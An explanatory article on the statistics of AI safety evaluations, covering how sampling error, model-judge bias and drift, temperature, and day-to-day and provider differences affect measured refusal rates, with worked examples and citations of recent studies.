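# Sampling error, day-to-day drift and route differences in model safety results

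## What a safety rate is and what its usual error bar covers

A safety rate is the share of responses in which a language model, given a fixed set of prompts, shows a particular behaviour, such as refusing or complying with a harmful request. A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each response for that behaviour. Developers and outside evaluators publish safety rates to compare models and to follow one model across versions. They usually report each rate with a binomial confidence interval, which is calculated from only the rate and the number of responses.

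That interval describes the chance variation within one run, meaning one pass through the prompt set on one day, through one route, with fixed settings. A route is how an evaluator reaches the named model: the developer's API, a cloud platform, a provider behind a router that forwards requests to several hosts, or the evaluator's own hardware. Someone who repeats the test a week later, or through another host, can get a rate outside the published interval even if no one made a mistake.

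### From prompts to a proportion

The evaluator chooses a fixed set of prompts, sends each one to the model once or several times, has the judge label every response, and divides the number of responses with the label of interest by the total. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali, writes the last step as a mean in which a response counts as 1 if its label is "refused" and 0 if not. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) computes non-refusal rates the same way, as k/N, with exactly 1,600 prompts per model.

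Labelling the responses is harder than calculating a rate from the labels. Language models have become the default judges in refusal studies, according to the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), and two such judges can disagree. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), two model judges gave the same label on a three-way scale to 89.1% of some 35,000 responses. The largest group of disagreements was 1,580 responses, or 4.5% of the total, that one judge called refusals and the other called partial. Replacing the first judge with the second could therefore lower the full refusal rate by up to 4.5 percentage points, minus any offset from disagreements in the other direction.

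Evaluators also differ in what they count. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology prompts, reports separate rates for strict refusal and partial compliance, since a model can be low on one and high on the other. *SomaliBench Eval* does not count "unclear" responses as refusals. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) drops trials its judge could not resolve. Its compliance rates are therefore upper bounds, because an agent that never names a choice hasn't complied.

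All of this moves the rate itself and leaves the error bar almost untouched. Two runs are comparable only if both use the same judge and the same counting rule. (Even then a model judge may label the same response differently on a second reading. If those slips are independent from one response to the next, they simply add to the chance variation within a run. If the judge's own provider updates it overnight, all the labels can shift together, and the evaluator will see what looks like a change in the tested model.)

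### The binomial standard error

Let Y be the label of one response, 1 for the behaviour in question and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a 1. The mean of Y is p. Because Y² = Y, its variance is p − p², or p(1−p). Variances of independent labels add, so the number of 1s among n responses has variance np(1−p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

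SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

Suppose a model refuses in 80% of 1,600 responses. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,600) = 0.01, or 1.0 percentage point. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.0 points, to each side, so it runs from about 78% to 82%.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls this the Wald interval and instead reports Wilson's score interval, which evaluates the variance at each hypothesised rate rather than at the observed one. For 80% of 1,600, Wilson's interval is 78.0% to 81.9%, almost the same as the Wald interval. The choice matters a lot when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. At exactly 0% or 100% the Wald interval has zero width, and *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* uses Wilson's because many of its conditions have those rates. For two cells in which a model refused all 100 prompts, *SomaliBench Eval* gives a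 Wilson interval of 96% to 100%.

Both versions treat all responses as independent draws with one common probability. Related prompts undermine the assumption of independence. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, the half-width for a single assistant rose from 7 or 8 points to about 18 when the calculation allowed for families of similar scenarios. The assumption of a common probability is false for nearly any prompt set, because models almost always refuse some requests and hardly ever refuse others. This variation between prompts is easy to overlook, but it determines which kind of repeated test the interval describes.

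Suppose one model refuses each of 1,600 prompts with probability 0.8, and another always refuses 1,280 of them and never refuses the remaining 320. The formula gives both a standard error of 1.0 point. If we run the same prompts again, the first model's rate will typically move by a point or so, while the second model's rate won't move at all.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance of an eval score into prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. With one response per prompt, p(1−p)/n estimates the sum of the two. The binomial interval therefore reflects the variation expected from repeating the test with new prompts from the same population and new responses, but on the same day, through the same route and with the same judge.

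*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a statistical model for evaluations that separates accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, the usual interval around a simple average is valid for accuracy across the wider universe but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

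Wang argues that the narrower target is seldom right, because most people who run an evaluation care about an underlying ability and not the specific questions. That's fair for a claim such as "this model refuses requests for malware". But someone checking whether a repeat of a published test agrees with the original is holding the prompts fixed, so variance among prompts doesn't contribute to the error. For that purpose, sampling error is the variation in a run's rate that comes from drawing responses at random, with prompts, day and route fixed. If responses are independent, its standard deviation is at most the binomial standard error.

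### Adding routes and days

Nothing in p(1−p)/n refers to the day or the route. The simplest way to bring them in is to write a run's rate as a sum:

rate of a run = μ + R + D + RD + e

Here μ is the overall mean across routes and days. R is a route's lasting departure from that mean, perhaps because a host serves compressed weights. D is a departure that all routes share on a given day, as when an update reaches every one of them at once. RD, the route-by-day effect, belongs to one route on one day: a host deploys a faulty configuration in the morning and fixes it the next. The last term, e, is the sampling error. Each effect has mean zero and a variance of its own, and if the effects are independent the variances add:

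Var(rate) = Var(R) + Var(D) + Var(RD) + v/n

The quantity v is the average, over the prompts, of the variance of a single response around its prompt's probability. It is at most p(1−p). Statisticians call the four terms variance components.

Only the last term contains n. All the responses in a run share the same R, D and RD, so averaging over more responses doesn't reduce those errors. The table uses one route, a true rate of 80%, v at its maximum of 0.16, and a between-day standard deviation of 2 points (assumed, not measured).

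| Responses per run | Sampling error (SD, points) | Sampling error and day together (SD, points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 6,400 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 25,600 | 0.25 | 2.02 |

Collecting 25,600 responses instead of 1,600 costs sixteen times as much but reduces the total standard error only from 2.24 points to 2.02. The published binomial interval shrinks from ±2.0 points to ±0.5.

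An evaluator with a single route cannot tell D from RD, since both make that route's rate change from day to day. The between-day variance on one route is therefore Var(D) + Var(RD). Similarly, comparing several routes on a single day mixes R with RD, so a temporary problem at one host looks like a lasting difference between hosts.

There is reason to include a term for the route. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, calls the model provider the biggest source of variance in evaluation results, especially for open models. Its evidence comes from capability tests, where cut-off or empty responses lower the score. The effect of such faults on a refusal rate would depend on how the judge labels an empty response.

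*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that one model version refused to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement in all fifteen runs through one interface, but returned a score through the API without ever refusing. That difference is too large to be sampling error, though it comes from a single prompt. A consumer interface may also add its own instructions, so the two routes may differ in what the model reads as well as in how the request travels.

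The same work shows how hard it is to detect a day effect in small runs. Another model, GPT-5.1 Chat, refused the prompt in 6 of 20 API runs (30%) in one snapshot and in 3 of 20 (15%) in a later one. The standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so chance alone could easily explain the drop, but the results are also consistent with a real shift of 10 points.

Researchers have fitted statistical models of this kind to language-model scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and the analysis split the variance into differences among texts, lasting differences among providers, and a residual. On average, differences among texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variance. Each provider was a vendor with its own model, not a host of someone else's, so this figure doesn't measure differences among routes, but the same method can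 be applied to them.

The additive form is a working approximation. A route effect of +5 points is possible at a rate of 80% but not at 98%, and the sampling error changes with the rate. Neither problem is serious for rates in the middle of the scale.

### Repeatability, intermediate precision and reproducibility

Measurement science has established names for these kinds of repetition, defined in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Repeatability is the agreement among results when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same over a short period, which JCGM calls a *repeatability condition of measurement*. Intermediate precision, in the text that OIML (the International Organization of Legal Metrology) publishes, is the agreement among results when the procedure and location stay the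 same but the measurements are spread over an extended period. Other conditions may also change, such as the calibration. For reproducibility, JCGM requires different locations, operators and measuring systems.

According to ISO 5725-1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), variability is smallest under repeatability conditions and largest under reproducibility conditions, with intermediate conditions between them. The standard's basic model has a general mean, a laboratory component of bias and an error term. Replacing laboratories with routes and adding a term for days gives the sum above.

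| Term | What changes between runs | Variance of a run's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | Nothing: same prompts, settings, judge and route, within a short time | v/n |
| Intermediate precision | The day | Var(D) + Var(RD) + v/n |
| Reproducibility | The day and the route | Var(R) + Var(D) + Var(RD) + v/n |

The fit is imperfect, mainly because a route can change the model being tested. In a laboratory comparison, different laboratories receive identical samples, so any disagreement comes from measurement error. ISO 5725-1 assumes this kind of comparison, with an identical item measured in exactly the same way by a process under control. But a host that serves compressed weights may really have a different refusal rate, and its users get that different model. A developer's update also changes the model, and better measurement would not remove that change.

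A team that tests through five providers is also still one laboratory in the ordinary sense. ISO (1994), in a part of the standard that it has since withdrawn, counted changes of time, calibration, operator and equipment within a laboratory as intermediate conditions, and a change of provider could count as a change of equipment. Full reproducibility would require a second team with its own code and perhaps its own judge. Under the vocabulary, a report should state which conditions changed and which did not, and for a safety rate that statement matters more than choosing the right term.

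ISO restricts the standard to results on a continuous scale, but a result may be calculated from many observations. A rate over 1,600 responses moves in steps of 0.06 percentage points, which is close enough to continuous. A single refuse-or-comply label is not a quantity, and for such cases *intermediate precision condition*, from the international chemists' union IUPAC, defines the term using "examination" instead of "measurement". The number of routes is a bigger obstacle. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), the earlier edition, states that its 95% limits may be considerably off with fewer than 30 laboratories, and an evaluator will rarely find 30 routes to one model.

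Papers on AI use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" more loosely than metrologists do. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measures repeatability as the similarity among 30 responses to an identical prompt, which is close to the metrologists' sense. But it measures reproducibility as the similarity among responses to differently framed versions of the same question. A high reproducibility score is therefore no evidence that responses would be similar on another day or through another provider.

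### The long-run mean and the next run

A confidence interval for the long-run mean is a range for μ, or for one route's average over many days, and its width approaches zero as runs accumulate. A prediction interval is a range for the rate that one further run will give. It cannot become narrower than the spread of individual runs, even if we know the mean exactly, because the next run will have its own day effect and sampling error.

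*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, which tests tool use, not safety. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the run scores are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 67.1% to 71.7%, but the 95% prediction interval for a twenty-fourth run is much wider, from 58.0% to 80.8%. A reader who used the confidence interval to predict a rerun would count many ordinary results as failures to replicate. Part of the spread comes from the judging, since the evaluator regenerates its scoring criteria on every run.

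Readers also mistake a single run's 95% interval for the range that would contain 95% of repeat results. Even without drift, that range is wider because the original rate and the repeat both carry sampling error, so their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of either. With 1,600 responses in each run, binomial chance alone puts 95% of repeats within ±2.8 points of the first rate, not ±2.0, and the ordinary 95% interval contains only about 83% of them. Adding the assumed between-day standard deviation of 2 points lowers that share to about 46%. With 25,600 responses per run, it falls to about 14%, because the interval narrows as that day's rate is measured more precisely, while the variation between days stays the same.

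Prediction intervals for safety results exist, but narrowing them takes more runs. *TACT-Bench* runs part of its suite three times on two models and gives a 95% prediction interval for one further run. It cautions that three runs may be too few to rely on and that the calculation assumes normally distributed values. With three runs, the interval extends about 5 standard deviations to each side of the mean, compared with about 2.1 for twenty-three runs. The interval also accounts only for the kinds of variation present in the repeated runs. If an evaluator makes all three runs on one afternoon through one provider, their spread includes no variation between days or routes, so the interval applies only to a fourth run that same afternoon through that provider.

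## Calculating the sampling error within one run

Because prompts differ, the binomial formula often gives the wrong error even within one run. It can overstate or understate the error, depending on whether a repeat of the run would use the same prompts or new ones of the same kind.

### Three standard errors for the same result

In an invented test, a model gives four responses to each of 400 prompts, for a total of 1,600 responses. It always refuses 300 of the prompts, never refuses 40, and refuses each of the other 60 one time in three. Its mean refusal rate is (300 + 60/3)/400, or 80%.

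If someone repeats the test with the same prompts, the responses to 340 of them will get the same labels, so only the other 60, whose labels vary, can change the rate. A response to one of those 60 has a variance of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the average variance of a response around its own prompt's probability, across all 400 prompts, is v = 60 × (2/9)/400 = 0.0333. The standard error is √(v/n) = √(0.0333/1,600), or 0.46 percentage points.

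The binomial formula puts p(1−p) = 0.16 in place of v and gives 1.00 point, because it counts the differences between prompts as chance.

Suppose the 400 prompts are a sample from a larger population of harmful requests, and the repeat uses 400 new ones. The new set might contain 290 or 310 prompts that the model always refuses, instead of 300. Let b be the variance of the refusal probabilities across prompts, which here is (300 × 1² + 60 × (1/3)²)/400 − 0.8² = 0.1267. With N prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the rate is (b + v/K)/N. Here that is (0.1267 + 0.0333/4)/400, which gives a standard error of 1.84 points.

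| Standard error | Formula | Value in the example | When it is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-prompt | √(v/n) | 0.46 points | The repeat uses the same prompts |
| Binomial | √(p(1−p)/n) | 1.00 point | Every response has its own randomly chosen prompt, or all prompts have the same probability |
| Prompt-clustered | √((b + v/K)/N) | 1.84 points | The repeat uses N new prompts from the same population, with K responses to each |

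For a yes-or-no label, b + v always equals p(1−p). With one response per prompt, the binomial and prompt-clustered formulas therefore agree, and both give 2.00 points for 400 prompts. They differ when an evaluator collects several responses per prompt and pools them as if each came from a different prompt. In the example, 1.00 point would be the correct error for 1,600 different prompts with one response each.

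The binomial interval here is more than twice as wide as it should be for tracking one model from day to day with the same prompt set, and would hide real changes. It is much too narrow for the claim that the model refuses 80% of harmful requests in general.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, into language-model evaluation. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. Several answers to one question then aren't independent draws, and he warns against calculating a standard error from the pooled answers. His formula corrects the ordinary squared standard error:

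SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different responses in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum runs over all such pairs, in both orders. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the correction is close to zero. If they always agree, a cluster gives no more information than one response. In the 400-prompt example, each prompt is a cluster of four, and the correction raises the standard error from 1.00 to 1.84. Dividing the standard deviation of the 400 per-prompt refusal rates by √400 is an easier way to get the same number.

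A cluster can also contain several prompts. Miller's examples are reading tests with many questions about each passage and a mathematics test, MGSM, with the same questions in many languages. Clustering raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, one of the reading tests, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, which is whatever the evaluator picked independently.

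Safety prompt sets contain many families of related prompts. An evaluator may translate one harmful request into ten languages, or wrap it in ten jailbreak templates (texts designed to stop a model from refusing). If 400 prompts come from 40 underlying requests, the request is the cluster, and the effective sample size may be closer to 40 than to 400. With a sample that small, the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem, may be unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are inadequate below a few hundred data points.

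None of this affects the fixed-prompt error. Once we hold the prompts fixed, responses to ten translations of one request are as independent as responses to ten unrelated requests, if nothing else links them.

### Prediction noise, data noise and how to estimate them

Wang calls v the prediction variance and b the data variance. An evaluator can estimate both from repeated responses to each prompt, but can't know either exactly, because a handful of responses gives only a rough estimate of a prompt's true probability.

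In a typical run of the invented test, the model might refuse 301 prompts four times out of four, 6 prompts three times, 17 twice, 24 once and 52 never, for a total of 1,280 refusals, or 80%. For each prompt with an observed rate r, we calculate r(1−r) and multiply by K/(K−1), here 4/3. The 30 prompts with one or three refusals contribute 1/4 each, the 17 with two refusals contribute 1/3 each, and the rest contribute nothing. Dividing the total of 13.17 by 400 gives v ≈ 0.0329 and a standard error of 0.45 points, close to the true 0.46.

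Without the factor 4/3, the result would be 0.39, which is too low because four responses vary less around their own mean than around the true probability. Adding prompts doesn't remove this error, because it has the same direction on every prompt. Wang shows this for the data variance in comparisons between pairs of models on MATH500, a mathematics test. With five answers per question and no correction, the estimates were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. With a single response per prompt, an evaluator can't estimate v at all.

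A more obvious method is to run the whole test several times and take the variance of the run rates. Wang compares the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and answers that are right half the time. Both estimate the same quantity, but the estimate from whole-run rates has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. The typical error is about 70% with the five run rates and about 3% with the question-level data.

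The question-level estimate and the spread in run rates agree on average only if chance acts on each prompt separately. If a provider changes something between runs and all the refusal probabilities move together, the run rates will spread out, but the question-level estimate from within each run will barely change. That makes the estimate a good baseline, because when run rates vary clearly more than it predicts, something other than response sampling is moving them.

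Wang also finds that probabilities vary among questions roughly according to a Beta(p, 1−p) distribution. For that distribution, v is exactly half of p(1−p), so the fixed-prompt error would be about 71% of the binomial one. In the invented example it is 46%, because the model has a settled response to 85% of the prompts. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, though, and refusals may not follow the same pattern.

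### How often refusals flip

Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* has the data to check this. It gave 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and the seed fixes the random draw. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial or compliance.

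Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses. Part of this variation comes from the boundary between refusal and partial help. The average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial responses count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Mixing temperatures also contributes. Among the five seeds at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. The flips also cluster by subject. In a detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning the most common label covered less than 80% of responses, compared with 22% of the hacking requests.

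These results give an upper bound on v. Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its responses that carry the most common label. With five responses per prompt, the estimated variance of a refuse-or-not label can't exceed one minus that index. At temperature 1.0 the mean index was 0.926 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.964 for Gemma 3 12B, so v was at most about 0.074 and 0.036. Both models refused a little under 80% of the time over all temperatures, so p(1−p) was about 0.16 to 0.17. The fixed-prompt error was therefore no more than about 67% of the binomial error for Llama and 46% for Gemma. For Qwen 3 8B, which refused 92.5% of the time, the same calculation gives a looser bound of 89%.

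Changing the seed can flip the label on a single prompt, but flips in opposite directions largely cancel in the overall rate. When Llama answered at temperature 1.0, a single response matched the majority label of its five seeds only 90.3% of the time. With 876 prompts, one response each and v no higher than 0.074, the standard error of the overall rate is at most 0.92 points, so the rate can hardly move even when a quarter of the prompts flip. Larsen's warning that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model is therefore right for a single prompt but too strong for the overall rate.

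### What more responses per prompt can buy

Extra responses to the same prompts reduce v/K but not b, so repetition has a limited benefit if the prompts stand for a population. The variance falls from (b + v)/N with one response per prompt towards b/N with very many, a reduction by a factor of at most 1 + v/b. In Miller's example, the questions' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two responses per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more can cut it by at most two thirds.

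Repetition can help less in real tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 recent LeetCode programming problems five times under each of two prompt templates, for 15,840 runs in all. LeetCode's own tests marked each program as passing or failing. The maximum factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 among the models, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%, because on average a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

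Zhou and colleagues also found that pooling all the runs into one binomial interval typically made it 2.05 times too narrow for a claim about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for a claim about the same 99 problems. The invented example's factors, 1.84 and 2.19, are close to these results from real models on code. They used a temperature of 0.3 and caution that higher temperatures would leave more variance for repeated runs to remove.

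With fixed prompts there is no such limit. In the example, the error √(v/n) falls from 0.91 points with one response per prompt to 0.46 with four and 0.23 with sixteen. Estimating v also requires at least two responses per prompt. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, and find that two or three runs are enough to do it.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used much more repetition. Four models answered about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories of AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0 and fewer at higher temperatures. The method treats each response as an independent trial with a failure probability that depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. Giving each prompt its own probability matches the assumption behind the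 fixed-prompt formula rather than the cruder binomial one. Estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

One of the models, Gemma 3N E4B, has a failure rate of 19.5% when failure means a harmful response or a non-refusal. The binomial error over its 9,000 responses is 0.42 percentage points, and the fixed-prompt error must be smaller. But if the 90 prompts are a sample from a larger population and each always produces the same outcome, the error is about 4.2 points, ten times the binomial error. Broadwater calculates confidence intervals for the temperature comparison by resampling whole prompts, which suits a claim about the population.

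Broadwater concedes that shared serving conditions could make responses correlated, in which case error estimates that assume independence would be too small. Correlation matters less when the results are used to predict the number of failures. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries predicts about 19,500 failures per 100,000, and correlation widens the spread around that prediction without biasing it. A change in the failure probability would make the prediction wrong.

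The definition of failure affected the results more than any of these errors. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. Adding non-refusals raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Adding incoherent text as well raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 7.8%, while Gemma's remained 19.5%.

Miller advises against lowering the tested model's temperature to remove sampling error, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In the simplest case, where a single word decides the outcome, a model at temperature 0 always chooses the likelier option. The 60 wavering prompts in the example would then never produce a refusal. This would eliminate the sampling error, but the rate would drop from 80% to 75%. Long responses don't follow this simple rule, and the rate can shift in either direction. Broadwater found that the failure rate of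 GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8.

### Random errors and bias in the judge

All these calculations use the labels as given. A model judge adds random errors, which vary each time it labels the same response, and bias, which persists every time.

If the judge labels a particular response as a refusal with probability q, the variance of one label is q(1−q), and two independent labels of that response disagree with probability 2q(1−q). Half the disagreement rate between repeated labels is therefore an estimate of the variance the judge adds to a single label.

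Larsen could measure that rate because the models sometimes produced byte-identical responses to the same prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the two responses differently in 0.44% of the identical pairs from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Halving these figures gives at most 0.002 and 0.018 for a refuse-or-not label. Llama's figure is negligible, but Qwen's is more than half as large as v in the 400-prompt example and would raise the standard error there from 0.46 to about 0.57 points. Identical responses may be easier than average to label, so noise on the full set of responses could be higher.

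Random judge errors don't require a separate term in the standard error, because the estimate of v already includes them.

Bias is harder to deal with. Let m be the share of true refusals that the judge misses, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly calls refusals. The measured rate is then

p(1−m) + (1−p)f

With p = 80%, m = 5% and f = 2%, the measured rate is 76.4%, and collecting more responses does not bring it closer to 80%. The judge's errors distort the difference between two runs much less if its error rates are the same in both. A true fall from 80% to 70% appears as a fall from 76.4% to 67.1%, which is 9.3 points instead of 10.

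Actual gaps between judges can be larger than this. In Larsen's comparison of two judges on the same 35,005 responses from Llama and Qwen 2.5, the refusal rate was 87.0% with Llama 3.1 70B as judge and 80.4% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judges' disagreements included 940 responses that one labeled as refusals and the other as full compliance. The gap between the two rates is 6.6 points, while the binomial standard error for this many responses is about 0.2 points.

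In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared judges of several sizes. They used SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model plays the user, the tested model replies, and a judge grades the conversation from 0 to 4. Each judge graded the same stored conversations. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the cases that a GPT-5 reference judge rated as serious failures. The share was about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, and 4% when the reference model checked itself.

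In the same work, the choice of judge had a partial η² of 0.25, meaning it accounted for a quarter of the score variance left after removing the other factors' effects. The partial η² for the choice of tested model was 0.52. Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the judges' disagreement is about the absolute level of the scores and shrinks when one judge scores both models in a comparison. Their argument fits the arithmetic above, though they didn't measure how much of the disagreement shrinks.

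### What temperature zero does and does not fix

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of the random variation in its labels, though many evaluators assume it makes them fully repeatable. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 1.01 at temperature 1.0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures, so lowering the temperature made the judge more consistent but not more accurate.

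A judge can give different verdicts on the same response even at temperature 0. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the open-source evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. On responses near the pass mark, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline responses still flipped, even when the judge was limited to the most likely word at each step. Seven borderline cases can't show how often ordinary labels flip. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 don't accept a temperature setting.

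The remaining variation arises because servers process requests in batches, and the arithmetic can round differently from one batch to the next. These differences can change the result only when two labels are almost equally likely. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested models as judges of safety, attributes the instability at temperature 0 partly to this kind of randomness in the serving software. It says a changed vote between two near-equal responses may be harmless, because it reflects a real tie, and recommends repeating such judgements and averaging them.

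Setting the judge's temperature to 0 also makes some random errors permanent. A response that the judge labels a refusal 60% of the time at a higher temperature is labeled a refusal every time at temperature 0. This can help when comparing runs, since the judge makes the same mistakes in each, but it doesn't help estimate the true rate, because averaging repeated readings no longer shows that the case was close.

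A temperature setting also does not prevent drift when a provider updates a hosted judge. If m rises from 5% to 10% in the running example, the measured refusal rate falls from 76.4% to 72.4%, even though the tested model's behavior has not changed. That 4-point drop is nearly nine times the fixed-prompt error of 0.46 points.

### Re-scoring stored responses with one frozen judge

To avoid judge drift, the evaluator saves every response in full, together with its prompt, date, route and settings. A live judge can provide provisional labels during the runs. After the last run, one frozen judge scores all the responses in a single session, with the same weights, instructions and settings. Any remaining variation between days can't come from an update to the judge.

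The judge should receive the responses in random order, so that any shift during scoring affects all days and routes alike instead of mainly those scored last. The safest choice is a judge with downloadable weights, run on the evaluator's own hardware. A dated version behind an API is less safe because the provider still controls the serving software and can withdraw the model.

To measure the judge's random errors, the evaluator has it score a random subsample again, in the same session and without access to its first labels. Suppose 14 of 400 labels, or 3.5%, change between refusal and non-refusal. With so few changes, the disagreement rate is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 6%. At 3.5%, the judge adds about 0.0175 to the variance of each label, which alone gives a standard error of 0.33 points over 1,600 responses. If that is too much, averaging three labels for every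 response cuts the variance the judge adds to a third. Tamba recommends that evaluators publish the disagreement rate along with the scores.

The evaluator can also use stored responses to detect drift in the live judge, by setting aside a few hundred and having the judge label the same ones on each day of testing. If their measured refusal rate changes by more than the judge's random errors can explain, the judge has changed. This check is worth doing whenever someone needs results before the final scoring, for example to decide whether a new model version is safe to release.

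Freezing the judge leaves its bias in place. For that the evaluator needs people to label a random subset, from which to estimate m and f. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

p = (measured rate − f)/(1 − m − f)

For a measured rate of 76.4%, the correction gives the original 80%. Uncertainty in m and f adds to the uncertainty in the corrected rate, so a small human-labelled subset can make the corrected rate less precise than the measured one.

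A single pair of error rates may not apply to every run, either. *Safer or Luckier?* concludes that model judges are not robust to artifacts, which are features of a response that don't affect its safety. If an update changes how the tested model words its refusals, even a frozen judge may miss more of them, which would lower the measured refusal rate even though the model refuses just as often. The human-labelled subset should therefore include responses from every period and every route.

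## How much a rate drifts between days

If a frozen judge labels every response, any difference between days beyond sampling error comes from the tested model, the systems that serve it, or the evaluator's code. The few published repeat tests suggest that a safety rate usually drifts with a standard deviation of at most two or three percentage points, and perhaps much less. Larger jumps occur mostly after a provider changes something without changing the model's name.

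### Why one model name can give different rates

Some of the variation comes from the same batch-dependent rounding that can make a judge inconsistent at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰. A computer evaluates this as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 next to such a large number, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

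A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on its load, and the model's arithmetic routines often group additions differently for different batch sizes. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks next. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so a single rounding difference can turn a refusal into a compliant answer.

Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that hosted models answer identical requests differently mainly because load, and with it batch size, changes. But load changes from minute to minute as well as from day to day, so an hour-long run includes many batch sizes, and most of the resulting variation is part of its sampling error.

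Providers also change the systems around a model. They can tighten a filter that blocks requests before they reach the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that precede a user's message, or install new serving software. A new filter rule affects every prompt of the relevant kind, so it could move a rate by several points overnight.

The evaluator may see no sign of such a change. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, note, citing a vendor's own documentation, that a fixed model identifier does not guarantee fixed behaviour. Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code meant to identify the serving configuration. Two of the four providers that Zhu and Zhang compared returned no fingerprint. At the other two, answers with the same fingerprint disagreed about as often as answers in general.

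Many model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases from the same families and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused slightly more often. If an alias moves from one release to the next, the refusal rate measured under that name changes by the full difference between them within a day.

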